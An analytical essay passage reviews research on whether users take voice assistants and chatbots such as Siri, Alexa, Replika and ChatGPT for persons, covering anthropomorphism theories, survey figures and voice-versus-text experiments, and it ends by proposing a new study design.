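Thirteen of the fourteen users started by playing with the assistant, asking for jokes and looking for the funny replies programmers had hidden in it. When they moved on to real tasks, they became much less forgiving. If the assistant failed at something important a few times, most stopped asking it to do that and kept to simple jobs such as reminders and the weather. Sarah, a magazine editor, said she had given Siri the benefit of the doubt before deciding, "no, you're always going to be rubbish". She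 also compared Siri to a bad boyfriend and a really bad PA. She was giving Siri a role and then complaining about how it played that role, which is a natural way to treat a character.

Users also seem to have personified the assistants designed to encourage it. Some called Siri "he" or "she", but nobody did this with Google Now, which had much less of a persona and which people described as a tool. Even technically skilled users recognised that Apple had designed Siri to seem to have a personality. This supports Clark and Fischer's claim that people look for the character a maker intended, although a comparison with only five Google Now users is weak evidence.

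Luger and Sellen's interviews raise a difficulty for this view, however. Users expected Siri to be a competent assistant, and the less they knew about technology, the more they expected. Luger and Sellen suspect that Siri's jokes raised expectations further, because users took humour as a sign of intelligence. If users knew they were only playing, it is odd that a joke would make them expect Siri to be better at practical tasks such as managing a calendar.

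According to Clark and Fischer's depiction account, people infer what a character can do from how it is depicted, so a character that speaks fluently seems to understand well too. This is harmless with a ventriloquist's dummy, because nobody relies on one for tasks such as remembering appointments. But an assistant has only some of the abilities its character implies, and a user can know that Siri is a character without knowing which abilities are real.

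Still, Sarah swore that Siri had once answered her sarcasm in an equally sarcastic tone. Siri in those years received only a transcript of what users said, so it could not have matched her tone. She may have believed the story or just been telling a good one.

Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019) studied more directly what users take the assistant to be. They placed Amazon Echo Dots in the homes of a small group of older adults, who moved between seeing the voice assistant as a "phantom friend" and as a "box with information". Beth switched in the same way between toasting the robot and talking over it, so Clark and Fischer can count this as support. But people who hadn't decided what the assistant was would also go back and forth. "Friend" is also a strong word for a character, since even theatregoers who love Hamlet don't usually think of him as company.

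### Children and people who don't notice any pretence

Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* calls Clark and Fischer's view controversial, and dozens of researchers commented in the journal that published it. Many objected that people treat robots as real social agents, not as "mere depictions". Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, answered that nobody would call *King Lear* a mere depiction. They accept that people have real emotions and get real things done with robots, and say their account predicts both.

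This view is harder to apply to children. Haber and Corriveau argued in their commentary that children treat robots much as they treat other sources of information, not simply as interactive depictions. Clark and Fischer point out that children understand pretending by the age of three or four, when they can step in and out of a game, announcing "Pretend I'm a witch" and then playing the witch. But Clark and Fischer also cite research in which children did not separate fictional worlds as adults do until they were seven or older, and they say that what children understand about robots at each age is an open question.

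Clark and Fischer rely partly on a study of ninety children and teenagers, aged nine to fifteen, who spent fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards 60 percent said that Robovie had feelings, and 89 percent said that a person could sell it, so at least 49 percent must have said both. Clark and Fischer's explanation is that the name "Robovie" can refer to either the character or the machine, and that the children meant the character when they said it had feelings and the machine when they said it could be sold. But a child would also say that a puppy has feelings and can be sold, so the two answers don't show that the children had two different things in mind. When the researchers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38 percent would not commit themselves, and some said that it was in between.

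Doll play is also an imperfect model for talking to Alexa. A child who speaks for a doll knows that she is making up its words. Alexa answers by itself, so a young child has to learn from someone else that there is a company behind it.

Other critics doubted that adults are pretending in any useful sense, since few would say that they were. Rueben thought that seeing a robot as a depiction would take more reflection than Clark and Fischer allow. Clark and Fischer replied that it takes hardly any. Readers absorbed in a novel don't have to renew their pretence with every sentence, and Clark shouts "Watch out!" at characters in television crime films. Reeves wrote a commentary on responses that need no thought, such as the lurch people feel in their stomachs when an IMAX film flies over a ridge. Clark and Fischer welcomed this and now agree that part of what people feel with robots is fast and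 involuntary.

That concession is sensible, but it makes the two views hard to tell apart. Reeves and Nass dismissed the idea that their participants were pretending because nobody mentioned it. If pretence can be quick, effortless and unspoken, neither that silence nor a polite answer to a computer can show whether someone is pretending. The views still differ on what people should do next. Someone who is playing along should be able to stop easily, as Beth did, and should not act as though the character could really suffer.

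Stibel and Barrett thought that a person from the twelfth century, with no idea what a robot was, would take one for a real agent. Clark and Fischer answered that mechanical birds and figures existed long before then, and that a medieval person who was introduced to the robot as people are today would have no more trouble with it than they do. This is probably right, but it makes the pretence depend on the introduction. People who answer the phone to a synthetic voice without being told what it is have no pretence to take part in.

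### When nobody wrote the line

The depiction account fits the early Siri's scripted jokes very well, but it fits replies composed by a language model less easily. Malle and Zhao anticipated something like this in their commentary, arguing that future robots will direct their own learning and actually perform the actions that current robots only depict. In *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, Carroll (2023) raised the related problem that interactive technology merges the character with the prop.

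Clark and Fischer recalled that in about 1970 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon suggested people would be able to talk with computers in ten to twenty years. Fifty years later, they wrote, there was still no such computer. They listed irony, empathy and the timing of turns among the things conversational systems could not handle. They added that robots, however humanlike, will always be artefacts intended to depict social agents, and that presenting them as anything else would be deception.

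The first part of this reply already looked weak when it appeared in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, and people now have long spoken conversations with computers. The second part may well be true, but it is about what the machines are and how companies ought to describe them, not what users take them for.

Clark and Fischer could have given a better answer from their own examples. Visitors to Disneyland chat with Snow White, whose replies aren't written in advance, so a character doesn't need a script. Apple still decides what kind of character Siri is, and a user who knows this can take an unscripted reply as Siri staying in character.

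The comparison is limited because the woman inside the Snow White costume chooses every line, while nobody chooses the words a language model uses to console someone. This matters more for Clark and Fischer than for most theorists, because they distinguish depiction from anthropomorphism by the maker's intention. People may imagine what they like about a car that won't start, but with a depiction they try to work out what its maker meant them to imagine. Apple means Siri to seem helpful, but it can't have meant anything in particular by a sentence it never saw.

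Clark and Fischer also accept a point from another commentary, by Wrede, Vollmer and Krach, that people stay absorbed in a character while everything goes smoothly and notice the physical prop when something goes wrong. Things went wrong often during the Kents' dinner, but they do so less often with newer systems. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising…*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) note that these systems keep track of context in open-ended conversation, adapt their style, and routinely use phrases such as "I think" and "I feel". They consider this a change in kind from rule-based chatbots that can invite users to treat the system as a social partner.

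Language models therefore weaken the account without refuting it. A user can still keep the device, the depiction and the character apart, and many people who talk to Siri AI surely do. But it is now less certain that users in general *know* they are playing along. The Kents, Sarah and the older adults all used assistants that regularly failed, and each failure reminded them that they were talking to a machine, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how well people remember this when the character rarely breaks down.

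## The view that it depends on the listener, and what users say they believe

One of Fischer's participants asked a robot dog how it was, and another told it to go straight. A third view starts from differences like this and holds that whether users take a persona for a person depends largely on who is listening and what they need at the time. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo set it out in *On seeing human* (2007), which proposes three causes to explain why people anthropomorphise some things at some times and not others.

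The first factor is how easily knowledge about people comes to mind and how well it seems to fit the object. Everyone knows more about people than about smart speakers. A speaker that has a woman's name and replies to "good morning" makes that knowledge about people easy to apply.

The second cause is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Waytz, in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, takes the term from a 1959 paper by White. For example, calling a car stubborn gives the driver an explanation for why it won't start. Harris (2020) predicts that people will anthropomorphise a thing more when it doesn't work as intended, because blaming its mind gives them back some sense of control.

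The third cause is the wish for company. People who lack connection with others should find more humanity in machines.

Unlike the two earlier views, this one predicts which users will see a person in Siri, and when. On this view, the machine's design also matters, because a human-like voice or name makes it easier for users to apply what they know about people. The effect of design may be modest, however. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of experiments on text chatbots, in which Klein found that human-like cues had only a small positive effect on users' social responses. The effect varied with the kind of cue and the task.

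The second cause conflicts directly with the depiction account. Clark and Fischer accept that people notice the prop when something goes wrong, whereas the three-factor theory treats a fault as a reason to imagine a mind. Emma Kent did some of both when she attributed Alexa's silence to dislike and then changed the command. Interviews with older Alexa users support Clark and Fischer on this point. In *“Phantom Friend” or “Just a Box with Information”*, Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar applied the three-factor theory to what seven people aged 65 to 83 told them over three weeks, and found the first and third causes useful but not the second. When Alexa failed to respond to them, these users called it an object or a program.

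### Agency and experience

Saying that someone sees a mind in Siri is still vague, because people distinguish between kinds of mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed online surveys about thirteen characters, including a five-year-old girl, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey applied a single question, such as which of two characters was better able to feel pain, to all 78 possible pairs.

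Eighteen of the questions were about mental capacities. Gray and colleagues used factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together, and the capacities fell into two groups. The first, which they called experience, includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, joy and consciousness. The second, agency, covers self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication, thought and the recognition of emotion. Agency in this sense is broader than the capacity to intend, decide and act, and a machine can more easily seem to have it.

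People rated God high on agency and low on experience. Bownds (2011), in *Distortions of mind perception in psychopathology*, quotes a later summary by Wegner's group that puts robots in the same class as gods and separates them from children and animals, whom people credit mainly with experience. Voice assistants probably belong with the robots. Siri remembers appointments, plans routes and communicates, so a user can credit it with considerable agency and still be sure that it has never felt anything.

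The two dimensions also correlate with different moral judgments. The more agency people saw in a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). The more experience they saw, the more painful they would find it to harm the character (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). A user who blames Siri for a missed appointment is therefore treating it as something that can act, while one who feels bad about insulting it is treating it as something that can feel.

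The method is limited because respondents only compared characters with each other. The scores show whether people thought Kismet could feel more than a frog, but not whether they thought it could feel anything.

*Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) connects these dimensions with the last two causes in the three-factor theory. People seek the company of friends, but they try to anticipate what enemies will do. If this carries over to machines, a user who wants company from Alexa should care most about whether it feels, while a user struggling to make it play a song should care most about what it is trying to do.

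### Who personifies an assistant

In *“Alexa is my new BFF”* (2017), Purington, Taft and colleagues looked for signs of personification in customer reviews of the Amazon Echo. Over half of the reviewers used the name Alexa, but most called the device "it". Those who personified it more also described more sociable uses and were more satisfied.

One of their results fits poorly with the three-factor theory. Reviewers who mentioned living with other people were more likely to personify the Echo than those who mentioned living alone. Pradhan and colleagues note that Lopatovska and Williams also found this behaviour mostly in shared households. If people personify Alexa because they lack company, those living alone should do it most. But people who live together need to talk to each other about the device, and a name and a pronoun make that easier. Someone who lives alone has less need of either,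 so the result may reflect how people talk at home more than how they see Alexa.

For *Imagine this smart speaker to have a body*, Carolus and Wienrich (2022), at the University of Würzburg in Germany, asked sixty people, nearly all students, to draw a smart speaker as if it had a body. Each participant saw either an Echo Dot or a Google Home Mini and had half an hour to draw. Of the 59 drawings counted, 32 showed a human, 13 a robot, five an animal, and only two the device itself. Drawings for the Echo were mostly female, while those for the Google device were more evenly divided, perhaps because only the Echo's assistant, Alexa, has a woman's name.

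Carolus and Wienrich had asked participants to draw a body, however, so even someone who had always thought of Alexa as a loudspeaker had to invent one. The participants also had little experience with assistants and didn't get to use the speaker in front of them. Their drawings show which image comes to mind most readily, which is the first cause in the theory, but they show very little about how people think of an assistant when they set a timer.

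The people who drew humans rated themselves as the most neurotic and the least keen on technology, while those who drew no human, robot or animal were the keenest. None of the personality differences was statistically significant, and the last group had only nine members, so these are at most differences to test in a larger study.

A more common approach is to measure people's general tendency to anthropomorphise. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory-of-mind in brain and behaviour* describes the standard questionnaire, which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley developed. Its fifteen main items ask people to rate, from 0 to 10, such things as the extent to which the average robot has consciousness. Some people may see minds everywhere, but the scores only weakly predict how people react to a particular machine. In *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”*, a study of robot pets,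 they accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in how alive the robots seemed and about 4 percent in how open people were to having one as a companion.

### Friendship, loneliness and the wish for company

The longest of these studies also comes from Würzburg. In *Long-Term Effects of Perceived Friendship with Intelligent Voice Assistants on Usage Behavior* (2023), Wienrich, Carolus and colleagues gave smart speakers to 106 students who did not already own one. The students kept them for nine months, and the published analysis covers roughly the first four months.

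After about fifteen weeks, 73 students rated how well various roles described their assistant, from 1 to 7. "Information source" averaged 6.06 and "friend" 1.20. The same students filled in a questionnaire designed for human friendships and reworded for a voice assistant. Its items covered topics such as attachment, frankness, and trust and loyalty, but did not include whether the assistant is a friend. The average was 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 6.

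Wienrich and colleagues go well beyond their data when they conclude that users see assistants as friends far more than they admit or realise. An average of 2.26 means that students mostly disagreed with the items. They gave their highest ratings to trust and loyalty, but a student can trust Alexa to sound an alarm on time without feeling friendship. The researchers then sorted the students into a "friend" group of 40 and a "non-friend" group of 33, but even the "friend" group averaged 2.82, well below the middle of the scale.

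Among the 48 students with complete usage logs, the two groups behaved differently. Over the study period, students in the "friend" group greeted the assistant or said goodbye to it about nine times on average, and the others less than once. The "friend" group also asked it more questions about itself, such as whether it had friends. They used more polite phrases too, 16 compared with 3.5, though a few very polite students could account for that gap. Both groups insulted it equally often, at 1.2 times per student.

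Friendship scores in the "friend" group rose over the study, but this may not contradict Heyselaar's idea that social responses fade with novelty, because the researchers formed the groups from the later scores. Students who happened to score unusually high that week were more likely to be placed in the "friend" group, and their earlier scores would look low by comparison even if nothing had changed. Scores for social presence fell across both groups, as Heyselaar would expect.

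The "friend" group was also lonelier. Its members averaged 3.0 for social loneliness on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the others. The gap in emotional loneliness was smaller. This fits the third cause in the theory, but a randomised trial in the United States found no such link.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting by text with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. On the first day, before learning their task, participants completed a standard loneliness questionnaire and rated how much they wanted company, support and someone to talk to "right now". Later they rated how capable Replika, or the word games, were of feeling pain, making plans, being conscious and so on.

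Among the 78 people who finished the trial with Replika, anthropomorphism had practically no correlation with loneliness (0.03) but a correlation of 0.40 with the wish for connection, which is substantial for a measure with three questions. Although the trial was randomised, this result is only a correlation, because the researchers could not assign anyone to want company. If some people simply gave high ratings to everything, the same link should have appeared among those who played word games, since they did credit the games with some human qualities, but their correlation was 0.07.

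In both of Guingrich and Graziano's statistical models of the trial, participants who already believed that AI had agency tended to anthropomorphise Replika more. This fits the idea that users attribute agency to AI more readily than experience. Belief that AI had experience predicted less anthropomorphism in one model and dropped out of the other. That result is hard to explain, and it may well be due to chance, since that model had twenty predictors for 78 people.

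Guingrich and Graziano suggest that lacking company differs from wanting it, and that people who have been lonely for a long time may distrust others and stop looking for company. Earlier experiments may have made people want company without making them lack it. In one, Epley and colleagues told people that they were the type to end up alone, and those people then attributed more mind to machines. If Guingrich and Graziano are right, the third cause in the theory still holds, but it is wanting company rather than lacking it. The Würzburg result doesn't contradict this, because the students did not rate how much they wanted company, and the lonelier ones may have wanted it more.

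A 65-year-old woman in Pradhan and colleagues' study shows how specific the wish can be. Every evening she sat with a group in the lobby of her building, where they all said goodnight to each other, so she could easily have scored low on a loneliness questionnaire. But she lived alone after a long marriage, and she missed hearing goodnight once she was in her pyjamas. "It was kinda nice having somebody say goodnight to me," she said of Alexa.

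### Four measures of one user

Researchers have inferred what users believe from the pronouns they use for the assistant, their behaviour, rating scales and direct questions. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 studies on the ethics of conversational systems based on language models and found that most agree on what anthropomorphism is but differ widely in how they measure it. Another participant in Pradhan and colleagues' study, a 75-year-old woman, shows how much the choice of measure matters.

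One woman in a study called Alexa "she" and "her", which would count as personification. But she used "her" when telling a visitor that she was getting ready to talk to Alexa, because saying the name would have woken the device. When she described Alexa making her laugh, a more human thing to do, she called it "it". A man in the same study said that "she worked fine" after a fault, as someone might say of an old car.

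Her behaviour also looked like friendship. She said good morning to Alexa and told it when it had been funny. Most participants were polite to Alexa, but the woman who missed hearing goodnight said she thanked it because her mother had raised her to say thank you.

The 75-year-old said of the conversations, "It's like somebody is standing there talking to me," and she pictured the faces of relatives she missed to go with the voice. She would presumably have scored high on a rating scale for social presence. Yet she also said of Alexa, "that's not a real person." She seems to have known she was pretending, because she added that you had to make it a phantom friend.

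So the same woman comes out as a believer on some measures and a sceptic on others. Different measures pick up how she refers to the device, how she was taught to behave, what the conversation feels like and what she thinks is true, so the mixed results don't seem to mean she is confused. Only direct questions are about what she thinks is true, so they are the best evidence of belief.

Self-reports also have a weakness, because people may be embarrassed to answer. One participant said that talking to Alexa felt like talking to a person and added, "Not that I'm crazy". Wienrich and colleagues would take such denials as a sign that users hide their real view, perhaps even from themselves. That is possible, but if a denial counts as evidence of hidden belief, no answer could show that a user lacks the belief.

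Measures that people can't easily control can disagree with questionnaires. *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* reports an example involving animals rather than machines. Younger adults anthropomorphised more than older ones on the standard questionnaire. But older adults were more sensitive to the animals' apparent emotions on a priming task, which tests whether a brief glimpse of one picture affects the response to the next. The results don't show which method ranks the age groups correctly.

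### How many people think AI is conscious

Surveys with direct questions about AI also give very different figures, mostly because the questions differ. In 2023, Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and 67 percent gave it at least some chance. That same year, the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey by Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, found that one in five American adults believed some existing AI was sentient. In 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked the American public for the probability that AI with subjective experience already existed, and the median answer was 5 percent.

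These results are compatible. Colombatto and Fleming's 67 percent includes everyone who didn't choose the very bottom of the scale, even someone who puts the chance at 5 percent. That person would probably say no if asked plainly whether any AI is sentient. The one-in-five figure is therefore the closest to a count of believers, and the 67 percent is better read as the share of people who won't rule it out.

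None of the three surveys was about voice assistants, and a person who thinks some AI is sentient may still regard Siri as a gadget. The surveys also predate the far more fluent systems of 2025 and 2026, so current figures could well be higher. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often ascribed more consciousness to it. Frequent use may have led to that belief, or the belief may have led to more frequent use, and the same uncertainty applies to Etzrodt and Engesser's regular users.

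### When OpenAI tried to retire a voice

Users sometimes reveal what a persona means to them when a company takes it away. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice the following month. Standard Voice worked from a transcript, as the early Siri did. Its replacement, Advanced Voice, processed sound directly and could respond faster and more expressively.

Many users complained that the new mode gave shorter, shallower answers and sounded artificially cheerful, and some said they were losing a companion. In September, OpenAI said it had heard that Standard Voice was special to many people, and that it would keep the mode available while it worked on their complaints about Advanced Voice.

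The protest shows that some people were strongly attached to a particular voice and manner, and that a technically more advanced replacement did not satisfy them. It does not show how many felt this way, since contented users had no reason to write in, or whether they valued the voice itself, since the length and style of the answers changed too. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had continued after the study, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. But those people had not chosen Replika, while the protesters had chosen Standard Voice and built habits around it.

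The protest is even weaker evidence of belief, since people can also miss a character they know is invented. Gray and colleagues' results suggest that people who see experience in something are reluctant to harm it, so a user who believed the voice could feel should have worried about what retirement would do to it. Complaints about short answers, lost routines and even lost company concern the effect on the user.

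## Whether a voice adds anything that text does not

It is hard to tell from the protest over Standard Voice, or from most other evidence on what a voice adds, how much the voice itself mattered. A spoken reply usually differs from a written one in wording, length and timing as well as sound, and people say different things aloud than they type.

Nass and Brave expected speech to matter a great deal, whereas the three-factor theory treats a voice as only one of several cues.

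### Schroeder and Epley's listeners and readers

Nicholas Epley, one of the psychologists behind the three-factor theory, and Juliana Schroeder tested the effect of voice by keeping the words fixed. In *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (2016), they had some participants read a script and others hear a person speak it, then asked whether a human or a computer had created it. They expected that removing the voice would make a person's words seem more machine-made, and that adding one would make a computer's words seem more human. In all four experiments, people were more likely to infer a human author from speech than from text.

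The first two experiments also tested whether seeing a speaker would have as much effect as hearing one. Some participants watched a video of a person performing the script, with subtitles in place of the voice. They were no more likely than readers to think that a human had written the script.

In the second experiment, a computer had generated the text. Of the people who heard an actor speak it, 60.0 percent mistook it for human work, compared with 32.3 percent of those who read it, a difference of 27.7 percentage points. The odds of making this mistake were 1.5 for listeners (60 to 40) and about 0.48 for readers (32.3 to 67.7), an odds ratio of about 3.1.

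The odds ratio is useful for thinking about newer systems, whose text many readers would take for human work anyway. If 70 percent of readers did so and a voice still multiplied the odds by 3.1, about 88 percent of listeners would, a gain of only 18 points. The ratio may well differ for such texts, but even if it didn't, a voice would have fewer people left to persuade.

The third experiment again found the advantage for speech over text, and the fourth tested what caused it. A flat reading, without the usual changes of pace and intonation, removed the advantage, so a human voice alone was not enough. Variation in pitch accounted for the effect statistically, but pitch may not be the only cue that matters, because someone who reads with a lively pitch usually also slows down, pauses and stresses the right words.

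The subtitled videos suggest that listeners did not guess that a human being had written the lines simply because they heard one. Viewers of those videos could see a human being, yet they guessed no differently from readers. The flat readings are also evidence against that explanation, because they too were in a human voice.

The more serious limit is that the participants heard human actors and judged who had written the words, not who was speaking. An actor who understands a sentence stresses it to fit its meaning, so the listeners were picking up signs of a real mind but attributing them to the author instead of the actor. No actor performs Siri's replies, and the user usually knows that the voice comes from a machine.

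### The same comparison with a synthetic voice

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024) compared text with and without a synthetic voice among 2,165 American adults aged 18 to 90. Participants clicked a button to put twenty prepared questions to a mock-up of a language model. The questions covered health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and included whether cancer is hereditary and how much salt is in a dash. Half the participants read the answers on the screen, and the other half read the same answers while a female synthetic voice from Google spoke them. The answers opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

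Afterwards participants rated the system on five scales: fake to natural, machine-like to human-like, unconscious to conscious, artificial to lifelike, and incompetent to competent. People who had heard the voice gave higher ratings overall. Whether the system called itself "I" made no difference to the ratings, perhaps because its answers all opened in nearly the same way and participants stopped noticing the opening.

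The voice had a small effect. The published statistics imply a gap of about 0.17 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen listener would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader about 55% of the time. Schroeder and Epley's odds ratio converts to about 0.6 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the studies asked different questions, but it doesn't suggest that an ordinary synthetic voice has as large an effect as an actor's.

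It is also unclear what the higher ratings mean. A shift from "completely fake" to "somewhat fake" added as much to the total as a shift from "neither unconscious nor conscious" to "somewhat conscious", so the voice could have raised the total just by sounding natural.

Cohn and colleagues also asked people to rate the accuracy of each answer, and those who heard the voice gave higher ratings. The voice raised the odds of a higher rating by about a fifth at most. The effect was weaker for medication and careers and stronger for health. This finding is probably less certain than it looks. The paper reports a standard error, a measure of uncertainty, of 0.004 for the voice effect on accuracy, but 0.03 and 0.04 for its effect on two other ratings by the same people. I suspect the software that fitted the model, because an eightfold difference is hard to explain in a single design. If the standard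 error were similar to the other two, the effect on perceived accuracy would still be detectable, but much less certain.

The voice had no detectable effect on three other measures: how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, and whether they would check the answer elsewhere.

These participants never spoke to the system. Those who heard the voice could also read the text, so the experiment tested adding a voice to text rather than replacing text with a voice. It also used only one voice. Cohn and colleagues note that a synthetic voice can make a system seem *less* human when people compare it with a better synthetic voice or a human speaker.

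Two older studies also suggest that a voice adds something. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) found that people anthropomorphised and trusted a self-driving car more when it spoke in a recorded human voice, but the talking car also had a name, Iris, which may have contributed. Jensen and colleagues (2000) found that pairs of people cooperated better when synthetic speech carried their messages than when they used text chat. Synthetic speech was fairly flat in 2000, so this result counts somewhat against the idea that a voice works only through lively intonation. But both partners were human, and a voice may have more effect on someone who already knows they are talking to a person.

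### Tasks, devices and bodies

The effect of an assistant's voice seems to depend on the task. *The Effects of Modality, Device, and Task Differences on Perceived Human Likeness* (2019) compared voice with text, phones with laptops, and practical tasks with ones done for fun. For practical tasks but not for fun ones, voice led to more favourable attitudes towards the assistant, apparently by making it seem more human-like. One would expect the opposite if speech mainly turned an assistant into a companion. Perhaps people having fun with an assistant already respond to its character, so a voice adds less.

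In the same experiment, an assistant seemed more human-like on a laptop than on a phone. This fits poorly with Nass's finding that people respond to the voice rather than the computer it comes from, although his participants judged a tutor's performance, not how human it seemed.

In *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024), participants watched a video of someone interacting with either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, which spoke in one of four voices ranging from less to more human. Both the voice and the body affected how human-like the agent seemed, and the voice may have mattered more. This agrees with Schroeder and Epley's videos, in which seeing a person added nothing to the text. But the experiment had no text condition, so it can only compare one voice with another. Participants also watched someone else talk to the agent, which is not the same as talking to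 it themselves.

Neither the voice nor the body affected trust. Haresamudram and colleagues used one measure of trust suited to people (competence, benevolence and integrity) and another suited to tools (functionality, helpfulness and reliability), and participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Trusting an assistant is therefore poor evidence that someone takes it for a person.

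Together with Cohn and colleagues' result for overall trustworthiness, this suggests that a voice affects trust less than it affects human-likeness. However, Haresamudram and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, covering 78 studies of robots and about 6,000 people, which found that human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect on trust. They also cite an experiment by Torre and colleagues in which a "smiling voice" increased trust and sustained it even when there was evidence that the agent did not deserve it. Tone may affect trust more than whether a machine speaks.

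### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The voices in those experiments read out fixed lines. The main evidence comparing voice with text in live conversation comes from a ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported by Fang and colleagues in 2025.

Participants had a conversation of at least five minutes with ChatGPT each day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging, more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic, which made nine combinations. The outcomes were loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down. None of these outcomes shows whether someone takes ChatGPT for a person, though a user who did might become more dependent on it.

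The paper's conclusions changed between versions. In March 2025, Fang and colleagues wrote that voice chatbots at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but that these advantages shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. OpenAI similarly reported that voice was associated with better well-being when used briefly and worse outcomes with prolonged daily use, and that the engaging voice did no more harm than the neutral voice or text.

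In the revised version of October 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. People who trusted ChatGPT more and felt more drawn to it socially also tended to show more dependence and problematic use.

The revised analysis is safer to rely on. The researchers assigned the voice but not the amount of use beyond the daily minimum, so the March finding about prolonged use compared people who chose to talk longer with people who did not. Lonelier people may simply have talked more. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that voice helps in small amounts and harms in large ones is relying on the earlier analysis.

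Voice may still have made a difference, despite the lack of a significant effect. With about 330 people in each of the three groups, a simple comparison would reliably detect a gap of about 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting scores would make smaller gaps detectable, but the analysis could still have missed an effect as small as the one Cohn and colleagues found.

The trial also did not isolate the effect of voice. The voice conditions changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it sounded, because configuring a model to be engaging affects its choice of words. Users also behaved differently. According to OpenAI, text conversations contained more signs of emotion than voice conversations, averaged across messages, although spoken turns may just be shorter and leave less room for such signs. If voice made ChatGPT seem more like a person but made conversations less emotional,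 the two effects could have cancelled out.

The researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others missed daily tasks or surveys. They also excluded 29 people who had been assigned to voice but typed instead. That exclusion could only affect the voice groups, so it left the groups slightly less comparable than random assignment had made them. Almost 70 percent of those who remained had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so the trial is a better guide to newcomers than to people like the Standard Voice protesters.

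### What the same trial shows about the words

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, give new results from these same 981 people, so their paper is not a second trial. They looked at whom participants would choose to talk to about personal matters. Over the four weeks, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. (People could choose both.)

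The share of people choosing AI rose by 11.6 points among those assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those with no set topic, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal topics. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is good evidence that what people talked about changed their preferences. People whose conversations contained more empathy from ChatGPT, or who more often attributed human qualities to it, were also more likely to prefer AI afterwards. This is only a correlation, and those people may have been more open to ChatGPT from the start.

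Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments entirely in text, which show that an AI can affect people's preferences without a voice. Participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger, then spent five minutes messaging one of the two, assigned at random. They knew which one they were messaging. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had messaged the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had messaged a person.

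Only people who had wanted an AI rated it above the human. The AI's replies to people who had wanted a human were just as empathetic, according to an automated check, so the difference lay in how people received them. If voices work the same way, studies that assign them at random will understate how much a voice matters to someone who chose it.

OpenAI's companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), looked at people who had made that choice. Besides analysing 31,857 conversations from the trial, it surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. The MIT Media Lab reports that emotional use was concentrated in a small group of heavy users, who were significantly more likely to agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend". An average over all users can hide such a group. The survey cannot show whether heavy use led people to see ChatGPT as a friend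 or the other way round, and calling ChatGPT a friend is not the same as believing that it is a person.

### An experiment that would separate the voice from the words

In a better experiment, everyone would speak to the same language model, which would receive only a transcript and no information about how its replies would be delivered. One group would read the replies. A second would hear them in a flat synthetic voice, and a third in the same voice with natural variation in pitch and pace. These three groups would get each reply after the same delay and could not interrupt. A fourth would hear the expressive voice with natural timing and could interrupt at any point.

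The conversations would still diverge as people reacted to what they heard, but the voice would cause this, not separate instructions to the model. To address the remaining uncertainty, the researchers could also play everyone the same replies at the beginning and take the first measurements then. They would repeat the measurements after four weeks, when the novelty had worn off.

Researchers would need to measure behaviour separately from belief. They could count how often people thanked the system or apologised for interrupting it, and ask them whether it could plan or feel and whether they thought anyone was there. Half of each group would know from the start that they were talking to software, and the researchers would explain the deception to the other half afterwards.

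If the flat voice had more effect than text, speech itself would matter, as Nass and Brave thought. If only the expressive voice had more effect than text, Schroeder and Epley's explanation would apply to machines as well as actors. Clark and Fischer would expect people who knew it was software to enjoy the livelier voice and perhaps thank it more often, but not to become more likely to say that someone was there. Their depiction account would have difficulty explaining a rise in that belief among people who had been told it was software.

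The experiment would need about 540 people in each group, or roughly 2,160 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between any two groups as small as the effect Cohn and colleagues found. That is about as many people as Cohn and colleagues recruited for a single session, and more than twice as many as remained in the ChatGPT trial after four weeks.

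## Which personality listeners hear in an assistant

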